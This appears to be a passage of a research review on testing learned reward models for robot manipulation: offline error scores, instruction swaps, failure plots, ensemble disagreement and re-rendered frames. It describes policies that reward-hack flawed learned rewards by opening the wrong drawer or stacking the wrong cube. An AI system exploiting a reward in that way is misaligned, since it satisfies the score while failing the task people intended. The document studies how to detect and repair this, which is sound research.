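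A lead of three trials means little by itself, but on both tasks a reward model with a lower RMSE always led to equal or higher success, which is better evidence. Without ties, the RMSE and success rankings of four reward models would match by chance only one time in 24 on each task, though ties make a match more likely. Cao and colleagues conclude cautiously that RMSE can help decide which reward models to try first.

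In a second experiment, they used progress scores to decide which recorded actions a robot should imitate while learning to assemble a toy airplane and a toy car. They compared Grana with SARM2, the competitor with the lowest average error on these two tasks. Grana had an error of 0.26 steps on the airplane and 0.32 on the car, while SARM2 had errors of 0.46 and 0.47. Policies trained with Grana succeeded in 58% of trials on each task, while those trained with SARM2 succeeded in 33% on the airplane and 42% on the car. Imitating all actions equally, without a reward model, gave 42% on both. The model with the lower error again did better, but SARM2 was no better than using no reward model. Each success rate comes from only 12 trials, so these differences are also uncertain.

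Researchers have tested many more reward models in language modelling, where training a policy takes fewer resources. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies. Kendall's tau between a copy's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy was 0.66 when the policy picked the highest-scoring of several responses, but only 0.47 when they retrained the policy with PPO. Copies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. For PPO, the most informative test pairs compared a very good response with a middling one, probably because a strongly optimised policy soon produces mostly good responses. Scoring five responses per question instead of two also improved the prediction slightly.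 *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, an earlier project, found that a benchmark comparing one solution with many others predicted policy results well, while the widely used RewardBench did so only weakly. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also start from the weak link between existing benchmarks and policy results. They advise designers to use the degree of overoptimisation, meaning how far a policy's true performance falls behind its learned reward, as a tool and not as the final goal. The errors in Wen and colleagues' models came from randomly reversed labels, whereas a robot's reward model may make the same mistake every time it sees a certain drawer.

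### What the scores average over

Researchers need many reward models and many tasks to find out how well an offline score predicts policy results. Extra training runs with the same few models are not a substitute for more models and tasks. Each of the robot comparisons covers three to five learned reward models and two to four tasks. If the true correlation were 0.4, a study would need about 47 independent results for an 80% chance of detecting it, roughly three times as many as Thiruvenkadam and colleagues had.

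The studies also use different offline scores, which may explain part of the disagreement. Pairwise accuracy and AUROC average over pairs of runs, so they can't show when a score went wrong. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues average predicted progress over each run before ranking the runs, so a brief false rise barely affects the ranking. RMSE averages over frames and has the advantage of accounting for scale. On a run with steady progress, a model whose predictions stayed near zero would have an RMSE of about 0.58. But a model that always predicted 0.5 would have an RMSE of 0.29, which is not dramatically worse than the 0.227 of Grana's best competitor.

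The less useful of two models can also have the lower RMSE. Suppose a run has 100 frames, and in the last five the robot has dropped an object and true progress has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1. A model that scores every frame correctly until the drop, then stays at 0.6, has an RMSE of 0.11. A model that scores every frame 0.12 too high has an RMSE of 0.12, although it gets every change right, including the drop. A robot trained on changes in the score would learn more from the second model.

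A score for local changes would be closer to what such a robot receives, but random predictions can do well on it. Cao and colleagues count how often predicted progress dips within three seconds of an annotated failure and is higher again after the robot recovers. A model that never lowers its score gets 0%. With about one score per second, random scores would get about 60%, because the lowest of three random numbers is often below both the one before and the one after. The published Robometer got 57.9% on the airplane and 68.5% on the car, so this measure alone hardly distinguishes it from noise. Cao and colleagues therefore also check whether well-executed moments score above poorly executed ones from the same step in other runs, where random scores would get 50%. Robometer got 69.0% on the airplane and 44.5% on the car. Training it on their target curves raised both measures on both tasks,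 but they did not test whether those gains led to better policies.

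## How to find the failure in a manipulation task

Offline scores predict only loosely what a robot will learn, so an engineer planning to train a policy on a learned reward has to look for specific failures. Tien and colleagues found the faults in their small networks with saliency maps and EPIC, but these are hard to apply to a video model on a real robot. Most of the other tests need only recorded runs and some labels, so an engineer can do them before training the policy.

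### Score the initial policy's failures by type

In the drawer experiments, an outcome tended to become more common if its mean reward was above the mean of the runs it could replace. Luo and colleagues turned this rule into a check with four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation scenes.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the candidate reward model.
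4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the runs they compete with.

Suppose 200 runs contain 40 successes with a mean score of 0.70, 30 wrong-object failures with a mean of 0.60, and 130 other failures with a mean of 0.20. The overall mean is (28 + 18 + 26) / 200 = 0.36. Wrong-object failures score well above that, so the check flags the reward model. If every run scored its group's mean, this model would have a perfect AUROC. Yet an optimisation strength of 2 would raise wrong-object failures from 15% to 22% of runs, according to the reweighting formula.

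The right comparison group depends on which runs wrong-object failures replace as they become more common. In the drawer experiments, training could turn any kind of run into a wrong-object failure, so the comparison is with the mean of all runs. On the stacking task, the initial policy chose a cube by its position. Training could make it stack more often, adding both correct and wrong stacks, or change which position it prefers, replacing correct stacks with wrong ones. Once the robot stacks reliably, only the choice of position matters, so the comparison is between wrong stacks and correct ones. In the placement that the check flagged, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. If wrong-object failures in the 200-run example replaced only correct runs, the comparison would be 0.60 against 0.70, and the check would not flag the model.

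An engineer can find out which case applies by swapping the two objects and running the initial policy again. When Luo and colleagues swapped the bright red cube and its near-red decoy, the share of stacks made from the first position hardly changed (74% and 78% in one scene, 17% and 23% in the other). A policy that could tell the cubes apart would have switched positions.

The check took between 120 and 512 runs in the studies, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. It predicted correctly in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions came before training. In the five studies it flagged, training on the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than training on the true outcome did, and in the other four it produced no more. That is a good record, but the studies overlap a lot. They cover two tasks and three initial policies, and eight of the nine used Robometer's scores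 in some form.

The check may also predict how much wrong-object failures will grow, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the drawer experiments that trained only a selector, the gap between the mean score of wrong-object failures and the overall mean correlated at 0.80 with the later change in those failures. The AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures correlated at only 0.10. These figures come from five training runs, and with so few, a correlation as strong as 0.80 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

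The rule behind the check is exact only for weak optimisation. Stronger optimisation favours the highest scores, so the top-scoring runs are also worth checking. For the second drawer policy, most of those runs were wrong-object failures.

The check can't detect behaviour that the initial policy never shows. It would have missed the spinning arm, which Tien and colleagues found only by training a policy on the learned reward and scoring it alongside a good one. The check can also miss a failure if nobody thought of the right category for it. Watching the highest-scoring failures before choosing the categories would reduce that risk.

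### Change the instruction and keep the video

A robot that handles the wrong object can get a high reward because the reward model's score doesn't depend on which object the instruction names. An engineer can test for this without new robot runs by scoring the same video under several instructions.

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on successful videos from scenes outside its training data. They scored every video with every instruction and arranged the scores in a confusion matrix, a grid with the matching pairs on the diagonal. Robometer's grid had the clearest diagonal of the models they compared. However, the instructions came from different tasks, so a model could do well just by recognising the kind of task.

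The drawer swap was harder because Luo and colleagues changed only one word of the instruction. Robometer scored runs that opened the middle drawer higher when the instruction was wrong. These runs averaged 0.68 with the correct instruction, 0.75 with the instruction to open the top drawer, and 0.76 with the instruction to open the bottom one.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of swap on 35 tasks for two-armed robots. For each successful run, the reward model had to predict a larger gain from start to finish under the correct instruction than under every alternative. The alternatives were either instructions from other tasks or four edited versions of the correct one, which changed the object, action, placement or a constraint.

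| Reward model | Correct instruction beats those of other tasks | Beats all four edited versions | Beats the version with a different object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 82% | 70% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79% | 53% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70% | 47% | 61% |
| Robometer | 82% | 29% | 54% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 29% | 13% | 36% |
| Dopamine 2.0, 8 billion parameters | 1% | 1% | 9% |

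Random scores would rank the original above all four edited versions 20% of the time and above the version with a changed object 50% of the time, so Robometer did little better than guessing on fine distinctions. Flora, which did best, learned from grades for partial outcomes and individual steps of a task.

The two models at the bottom are below chance because ties count against them. Changing the object left RoboReward's predicted gain unchanged in half of the runs, and Dopamine's in 72%. Dopamine still scored successes above failures in 86% of pairs, so an engineer who looked only at that figure would not notice the problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that Dopamine's scores depend mainly on the task demonstration it also receives, and hardly at all on the instruction.

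Even a model that passes the swap can mis-rank runs during training, because training keeps the instruction fixed and changes the behaviour. Suppose a run that opens the middle drawer scores 0.6 when the instruction is to open the middle drawer and 0.5 when it is to open the top one. A run that opens the top drawer scores 0.7 and 0.8 under the same two instructions. Each run scores higher under the instruction it carried out, so the model passes. But a robot told to open the middle drawer would get a higher reward for opening the top one, 0.7 instead of 0.6. Finding this failure requires comparing different runs under the same instruction as well, as the four-step check does.

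### Plot the reward around known mistakes

To test how a reward model scores clumsy execution, such as dropping the right object, an engineer can mark the moments in recorded runs when the robot drops something, gets stuck or tries again, and plot the score over time against those marks. Swapping instructions on successful runs doesn't test this. If the policy receives a reward at every step, the engineer needs to know whether the score falls when the robot loses progress. This matters less if the policy receives only one reward at the end of the run, as in Luo and colleagues' main experiments.

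Nie and colleagues describe a way to mark such events without estimating percentages of progress. For each event, the annotator records its type, a reference moment, the interval it covers and, if the robot recovers, when recovery is complete. A missed grasp counts as lost progress only if the robot was already holding the object. The robot has not recovered until it restores what it lost, even if it is moving again. Some cases are still hard to classify under these rules. On 8,146 runs from RoboArena, human annotators and the language model GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on the main category 88% of the time.

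An engineer without labelled failures can start with existing test sets. *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced Suboptimal-Value-Bench, which has 800 imperfect runs by several kinds of robot, with frames labelled by people. According to Nie and colleagues, it converts marked hesitations and retries into reference progress curves, which the engineer can plot next to a model's scores. REBOOT, a collection of precise assembly tasks, gives the times of failures and recoveries. A comparison in *FailPoint-X* (2026) lists 1,080 of each for REBOOT, but those failures were deliberately injected and may differ from the mistakes a policy makes by itself. *FailPoint-X* is a benchmark for teaching policies to recover. Its recordings could suit this test better, because its failures come from a fixed policy and it marks the interval in which each one begins.

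The engineer's own demonstrations are another source. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) points out that demonstrations often contain retries, which take little effort to label and which most methods ignore or discard.

Liu and colleagues recorded three versions of the same mistake: one where the robot carries on, one where it corrects the mistake, and one where it tries to correct it and fails. The score should fall at the mistake in all three. If the robot carries on, the score should not rise again. If the robot attempts a correction, the score should rise during the attempt, then rise further if the attempt succeeds or fall if it fails. A model passes a version only if its score moves in the right direction at every stage.

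Robometer passed 25% of the time. RoboFAC, the best model that did not receive a demonstration, passed 34% of the time, while tossing a coin for each stage would pass about 17% of the time. One requirement is debatable, because a cautious model that left its score unchanged until the result of a correction was visible would fail. But Robometer was also inaccurate about when mistakes began. Its largest fall in score began, on average, 30% of the run's length away from the start of the mistake. If mistakes were spread evenly over the runs, always guessing the midpoint would be off by only 25% on average.

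One test that needs no annotation is to play a successful run forwards and then backwards and check that the score falls in the second half. TOPReward's score is the probability that a general vision-language model assigns to the task being complete. Its larger version had a value-order correlation of 0.94 on forward video, but its average over the two halves was only 0.25. Robometer's average was 0.89, but it was trained on rewound videos, and its poor results on recorded mistakes suggest that success on this test doesn't carry over to such mistakes.

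### Compare several reward models

A plot of mistakes covers only those someone has recorded and recognised. Even without labels, disagreement among reward models can flag unfamiliar states.

In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) trained three small networks on the same comparisons, each with different random starting weights and batches. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the three scores, which they expected to be high where the networks had seen few labels. They used it to encourage a simulated robot to explore such states, but an engineer could also use it to decide which recorded states to inspect. For example, if three models score a state 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.29, and the engineer should probably watch the video. If the models use different scales, as Robometer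 and RoboReward do, the engineer can first convert their scores to a common scale, or instead compare how the models rank the runs.

Agreement is much less informative, because models can share an error. If a jammed cup looks like a placed one on camera, three networks trained on the same images may all give it the full reward, and the standard deviation will be zero. Separately developed models can also share errors. On the drawer task, RoboReward gave wrong-object failures and successes the same mean score, 0.95, and Robometer's means differed by only 0.03. Both models come from Qwen3-VL, so they may share its weaknesses. Models can also share errors without a common origin. The three reward models that Tian and colleagues tested differ considerably in design, but all over-rewarded behaviour that people would penalise.

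### Count outcomes while the policy trains

Some failures appear only after training begins, so the engineer also needs a measure of outcomes that does not come from the reward model. *RoboStep* (2026), for example, uses the simulator's test for task success only for evaluation and withholds it from both the policy and the model that tracks its progress.

Because some successes on the drawer task also opened the upper drawer, Luo and colleagues measured the share of all runs, successful or not, in which that drawer opened more than 20 mm further. This share rose by 15.7 percentage points after Robometer training and by 5.0 points after training on true completion. Their main result changed little with the threshold, as Robometer training raised wrong-object failures by 10 to 12 points at any threshold from 5 to 50 mm.

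Detecting such changes takes more test runs than many robot studies use. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong-object failures from 14% to 25%, an engineer would need about 200 runs before training and 200 after it. With only twenty trials at each checkpoint, the engineer would usually miss the rise. Monitoring also can't reveal a problem until some of the training is done, and it covers only the outcomes that someone chose to count.

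### Repair the reward to test the diagnosis

If a diagnosis is right, removing the supposed cause should remove the failure. Luo and colleagues suspected that the reward model, Robometer, gives wrong-object failures high scores because an object moves as it would in a success, even though the instruction names a different one. To test this, they changed the images but not the model. After each simulated run, they restored the simulator's state for each of the eight frames, moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and rendered the frames again for Robometer to score. The robot and the named objects stayed as they were in the run, so if the robot had opened the wrong drawer, the new frames showed that drawer in its original position.

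| Mean score on the initial policy's runs | Wrong-object failures | Successes | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, original frames | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Drawer, re-rendered frames | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Stacking, original frames | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Stacking, re-rendered frames | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The re-rendered reward passes the four-step check on both tasks. The scores support the diagnosis even before any training, because wrong-object failures lost most or all of their score while successes kept theirs.

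Training confirmed this. In the stacking placement, training on the original reward had raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. Training on the re-rendered reward reduced them from 20% to zero in all three runs, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, with a margin of error of 3.7. Training on true completion gave similar results. On the real arm, policies trained with re-rendering opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, versus 24.2% for those trained on the original frames, and success rates were about the same.

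Re-rendering the frames might itself have changed the scores, so Luo and colleagues ran a control in which they re-rendered the frames without putting any objects back. The three stacking policies trained this way made 91, 88 and 47 wrong stacks in 128 test runs, up from 26 before training. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures rose from 72 to 133 of 512 runs. The fix therefore came from putting the objects back.

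Three simpler remedies did not work:

- **Gentler optimisation.** From the second initial policy, a quarter of the training raised success by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7. The full training raised them by 8.4 and 3.8 points. Stopping early would have limited the damage, but at the cost of most of the benefit.
- **Subtracting the score under the other drawer's instruction.** This should cancel the credit for opening just any drawer. But the subtraction left successes with an average of −0.07 and wrong-object failures with +0.02, so it ranked the failures higher. The AUROC between the two was only 0.19.
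- **Giving no reward if an unnamed object moves.** In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the robot had moved another drawer by more than 1 mm, so this rule took away the reward for nearly every success. Training on it reduced successes from 88 to 25 of 512 runs. A looser limit might have worked better.

Re-rendering removes the reward for moving the wrong object but adds no penalty for it. If the robot knocked over a glass that the instruction didn't mention, the new frames would show the glass standing, so the reward model could not penalise the accident. Re-rendering could also create impossible scenes if the robot had to move an unnamed obstacle out of the way.

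### Without a simulator

On a real robot, nobody can put the objects back and film the same run again, but most of the tests still work. Instruction swaps, plots of the score over time and comparisons of reward models need only video. The four-step check also needs outcome labels, which a person can supply by watching a few hundred runs. Labelling all 5,040 runs each time the robot is trained would defeat the purpose of a learned reward.

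Luo and colleagues applied the check to 120 videos of the initial policy on their real cabinet. The mean score was 0.10 for all runs and 0.59 for the ten wrong-object failures, so the check flagged Robometer there too. Ten is a small sample, but the gap is far larger than its margin of error. This was not a full test of the prediction, because the policies they ran on the robot had trained in simulation on simulated images.

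Comparing failure rates on a robot takes many attempts. In an earlier trial with 40 attempts per policy, Luo and colleagues saw wrong-object failures rise from 22.5% to 37.5% after Robometer training, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The later experiment, with 120 attempts per condition, gave a clear result. They also alternated between policies in random order so that gradual changes in the lighting or hardware wouldn't favour one of them.

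Two repairs are still possible. One is to train the policy in a simulated copy of the scene with re-rendering and then move it to the robot, as Luo and colleagues did with a full-scale match of their cabinet. The other is to train a small classifier on labelled outcomes and use it as the reward. Their drawer classifier raised success in simulation without increasing wrong-object failures. It learned from 384 labelled runs, using only features from the policy's own cameras as input. The simulator supplied the labels, but a person could label that many videos. Some of the runs came from policies already optimised against learned rewards, so an engineer who copied this approach would probably need to train a policy on the flawed reward first and label its runs.
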